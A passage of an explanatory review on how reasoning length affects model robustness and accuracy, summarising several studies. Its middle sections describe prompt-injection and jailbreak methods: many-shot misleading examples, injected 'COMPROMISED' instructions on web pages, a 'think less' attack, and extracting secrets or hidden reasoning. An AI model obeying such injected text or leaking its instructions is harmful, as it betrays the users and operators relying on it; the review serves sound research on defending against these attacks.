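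An opponent might interfere with the reasoning instead of the question. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly written reasoning with steps missing or unnecessary steps added. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed by at most one percentage point, while that of the older GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% to 96% when the reasoning contained extra steps. When the reasoning contained mathematical errors, some models found and corrected them, but others continued despite the contradiction.

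Newer and larger models do better on many of these tests, but the experimenters fixed the alterations in advance. Accuracy on a fixed set of rewordings is only an upper limit on accuracy against an opponent who keeps searching for rewordings that cause more errors. The same is true of accuracy under a fixed set of attacks on images.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

A model can also be unreliable when nobody is trying to make it fail. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. It reports the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. The 80% length is shorter because models fail more often on longer tasks.

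The length of task a model can handle can depend heavily on the success rate required. Suppose a model's odds of success are inversely proportional to task length, and it succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks. Its odds are then 4 to 1 on one-hour tasks, so its 80% length, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is one hour. A 99% success rate requires odds of 99 to 1, which limits tasks to about two and a half minutes. Real ratios between these lengths depend on how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the steepness stays the same while the model improves, the 80% length remains the same fraction of the 50% length.

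Both lengths describe average reliability over a sample of tasks, so they don't measure resistance to attack. Even if a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, an opponent who could choose the task would choose one that the model always fails.

### More computation against misleading instructions

In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* that longer reasoning made two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to mislead. They changed only how much the models reasoned and did not train them against the attacks.

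The clearest results come from addition, multiplication and MATH, a standard collection of mathematics problems. Each prompt told the model to ignore everything between two markers, and the attacker could write anything there except the closing marker. If the question was 66 × 53, for example, the correct answer was 3,498, and the attacker tried to make the model answer 42, 3,499 (one more than the correct answer) or 24,486 (seven times the correct answer). Nothing between the markers changes the question, so anyone can tell whether an attack has succeeded.

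One attack filled the space with many worked examples that ended in the kind of wrong answer the opponent wanted. The attack worked better with more examples, but for any fixed number, its success rate approached zero as the models reasoned longer. In another attack, a second language model tried up to 25 times, revising its message after each failure.

A third attack needed access to the model's parameters, an unrealistic advantage because ordinary users don't have it. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and this attack tuned those numbers directly instead of choosing words. Longer reasoning still helped the model resist on nearly all tasks, but an attacker with enough tuned tokens often succeeded even at the highest levels of reasoning tested.

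Longer reasoning also protected models that answered factual questions from a web page where an attacker had inserted instructions to reply "COMPROMISED". The attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings.

Zaremba and colleagues argue that longer reasoning, unlike adversarial training, also improves ordinary performance. For the text tasks, they base this claim on earlier OpenAI results. They measured both ordinary and adversarial performance only for images. With more reasoning, accuracy generally rose from roughly 88% to 93% on a set of ordinary pictures and from roughly 54% to 60% on altered copies of them, leaving a gap of more than 30 points. The alterations came from an attack on a different model, Google's Bard, so an attack designed for OpenAI's model might have lowered accuracy more.

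Longer reasoning did not always help. With the "seven times" goal, attacks at first succeeded more often as the models reasoned more, because a model needs some reasoning to work out the true answer and multiply it by seven. With still more reasoning, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero. In some tests where the attacker sought forbidden content, longer reasoning helped little, which Zaremba and colleagues attribute largely to ambiguity about what the rules forbid.

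An opponent can also manipulate how much a model reasons. In Zaremba and colleagues' "think less" attack, added text led the model to cut its reasoning short, which left it open to the misleading examples. This worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. A defender could watch for unusually short reasoning, but very long reasoning was a warning sign too. Higher settings improved robustness on average, but attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than on cases of median length, at every setting except the lowest. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model was stuck in unproductive loops in these long cases, and that an opponent could cause such loops deliberately.

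### When the reasoning is exposed

Smaller open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, also benefit from longer reasoning. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) controlled the length of reasoning by cutting a model off after a fixed number of tokens and asking for its answer, or by adding the word "Wait" if it stopped too soon. In one test, the models had to follow a main instruction and ignore a second one hidden in the data. QwQ-32B ignored the hidden instruction about 35% of the time after 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% after 16,000. The prompt had told it to ignore such instructions, and longer reasoning gave it more opportunity to apply that rule.

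These figures count only the final answer. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the opponent's unwanted text appeared in the reasoning. By this measure, the robustness of another model, R1-Qwen-14B, fell from about 90% to below 20% over the same range of lengths.

They explain the fall with a simple calculation. If each token of reasoning has at least a probability p of revealing something it should not, whatever came before, the probability of at least one such token among L is at least

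$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, the chance of a leak is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. This assumes the risk per token never falls to zero. Writing more would do no harm if a model could reliably keep the secret out of its reasoning.

The danger also depends on the opponent's goal. An opponent who wants to change the final answer succeeds only if the model follows the hidden instruction in its answer. The instruction may appear in the reasoning because the model is rejecting it. But if the opponent wants a password from the model's private instructions, it is enough for the password to appear once in visible reasoning. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction and warn that lower scores on the reasoning do not always mean a practical risk.

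Hiding the reasoning reduces the risk but may not remove it. Some models operate other software while they reason, so an unwanted command can take effect before the final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models how to write such commands. A model from Microsoft's Phi series resisted every attack when it reasoned for 100 tokens, but only about 87% when it reasoned for 8,000. The commands were not connected to real software, so the result is only a first indication of what might happen in practice. In a separate public contest, people made o1-preview and o1-mini reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

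### Longer reasoning that lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can also make the final answer worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where this happens. In one, a model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then has to say how many fruits it has, which is always two.

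The experiments varied the length of reasoning in two ways. Some set a target amount of reasoning, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. Others compared a model's shorter and longer answers across five attempts at each question. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, while OpenAI's o3 was more stable. When the irrelevant text was Python code, Opus 4 fell to about 80%, while o3 improved when asked to reason for longer.

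The written reasoning suggests why. The models tried to use every piece of information in the question, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the irrelevant details. They also reacted to familiar wording. One question mentioned a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox and started calculating. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate on such questions, apparently because the additions made the paradox harder to recognise.

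A similar effect appeared when models predicted students' grades from realistic data, such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this, so the error arose partly because the model lacked information about which facts mattered.

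Comparing a model's short and long answers does not prove that length causes errors, because a confused model may write more. On logic puzzles, longer answers were less accurate for Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1. The results were less consistent when Gema and colleagues asked for a given amount of reasoning. Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered, and o3 did better with more reasoning on the largest puzzles. Experiments that request more reasoning are therefore better evidence of harm from longer reasoning, although the models only roughly followed the request.

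*Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the same comparison of five answers to each question. Without distracting text, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others. With text that looked relevant but wasn't, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model. The distracting text also made the models write more, which is consistent with confusion causing longer answers as well as longer answers causing confusion.

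Gema and colleagues built their tasks to expose this weakness, so the results do not show how common it is. On four standard arithmetic benchmarks, the models stayed highly accurate no matter how long they reasoned. One of the four contains irrelevant text, so irrelevant text does not always make longer reasoning harmful.

### What training for reasoning can cost

Training a model to reason may weaken its other abilities even if nobody attacks it. In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) compared chat models with reasoning models that other developers had made from them by distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger model. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro, which has difficult questions on many subjects, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer.

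| Model | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the original | 54.44% | 67.84% |
| OpenThinker-7B, made from it | 39.04% | 34.20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the original | 67.07% | 77.26% |
| OpenThinker-32B, made from it | 58.13% | 54.16% |
| s1.1-32B, made from it | 43.77% | 37.34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the original | 70.54% | 89.83% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, made from it | 71.57% | 76.89% |

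Every reasoning model became worse at following instructions. In one case, a user asked for a reply that ended with an exact phrase, and the model planned a suitable reply but added the word "the" to its last sentence. Accuracy on general questions fell for all the models except the one based on Llama, which improved slightly.

The two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models were trained from the same original model, but one lost 9 points on MMLU-Pro and the other lost 23, so the size of the loss depends on the training recipe. Models that learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, could not be compared in this way because their developers had not released versions from before and after that stage of training.

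Some of the loss may come from how a model reasons rather than from lost abilities. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the reasoning of s1.1-32B, which then answered from the summary. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 43.77% to 69.61%, above that of the original chat model, and its IFEval score rose to 54.16%. But GPT-4o may have corrected mistakes while summarising, which could account for part of the gain.

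Skipping the reasoning also improved both scores for s1.1-32B, but it lowered the MMLU-Pro score of R1-Distill-Llama-70B from 71.57% to 41.17%. A rule such as "reason less" would therefore help some models and badly harm others. Zhao and colleagues recommend adjusting the amount of reasoning to the task.

### Benchmark gains and weak generalisation

Higher scores on a reasoning benchmark may also exaggerate how much a model has learned. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The larger model's score on MATH rose from 68.8% to about 74.0%, whether it was trained on the separate training problems or on the test problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that success on unseen problems from the same benchmark no longer distinguishes good generalisation from poor. A more favourable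 interpretation is that the model did not merely memorise answers during this form of training.

To find out how far the improvement extended, the models were trained on 2,000 problems with similar content and tested on five groups of other problems, from the most similar to the least. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 points on the least similar. The smaller model gained 2.25 points and lost 3.75 on the same two groups. These changes fit the idea that specialising worsens performance on dissimilar problems. But each group contained only 80 problems, so the losses amount to two and three problems, and they are less well established than the shrinking of the gain as similarity fell.

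Averages can also hide weaknesses on hard problems. Chen and colleagues trained five models, each on a different level of difficulty. Their average accuracy across all five levels ranged only from 78.6% to 80.1%. On the hardest level, though, the model trained on it scored 9.12 points higher than the others did on average, compared with 2.62 points on the easiest. That model had seen the same problems in training, so the comparison overstates its advantage on new hard problems.

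Another test changed the rules of mathematics. For example, if a problem says that addition comes before multiplication, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The two trained models often applied the usual rules anyway, and scored 36.0% and 41.2% on these problems, compared with 64.2% and 74.8% on ordinary ones. Because the altered problems have different correct answers, the test measures flexibility rather than resistance to rewording. Chen and colleagues did not report how the models did on these problems before reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that the training caused the weakness.

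### Trade-offs and gaps

The rewording tests change only the input, not the model or its settings, so they can show a gap between typical-case and adversarial-case performance but not a trade-off. In the experiments where Zaremba and colleagues measured both while varying the amount of reasoning, both improved.

Exposed reasoning and misleading text come closest to a real trade-off between typical-case and adversarial-case performance. Long reasoning helps with hard mathematics, but it may also make a model more likely to leak a secret or miscount two pieces of fruit. Wu and colleagues and Gema and colleagues each found that a setting which is useful elsewhere did harm, though neither showed the gain and the loss in a single experiment. Much of the conflict comes from using the same setting everywhere. A system that kept its reasoning private and recognised easy questions could avoid part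 of it, although an opponent might then try to make hard questions look easy.

The losses from distillation reflect a different trade-off, between reasoning and other ordinary abilities. Learning to reason doesn't cause a fixed amount of loss, because the losses vary widely from one training recipe to another.
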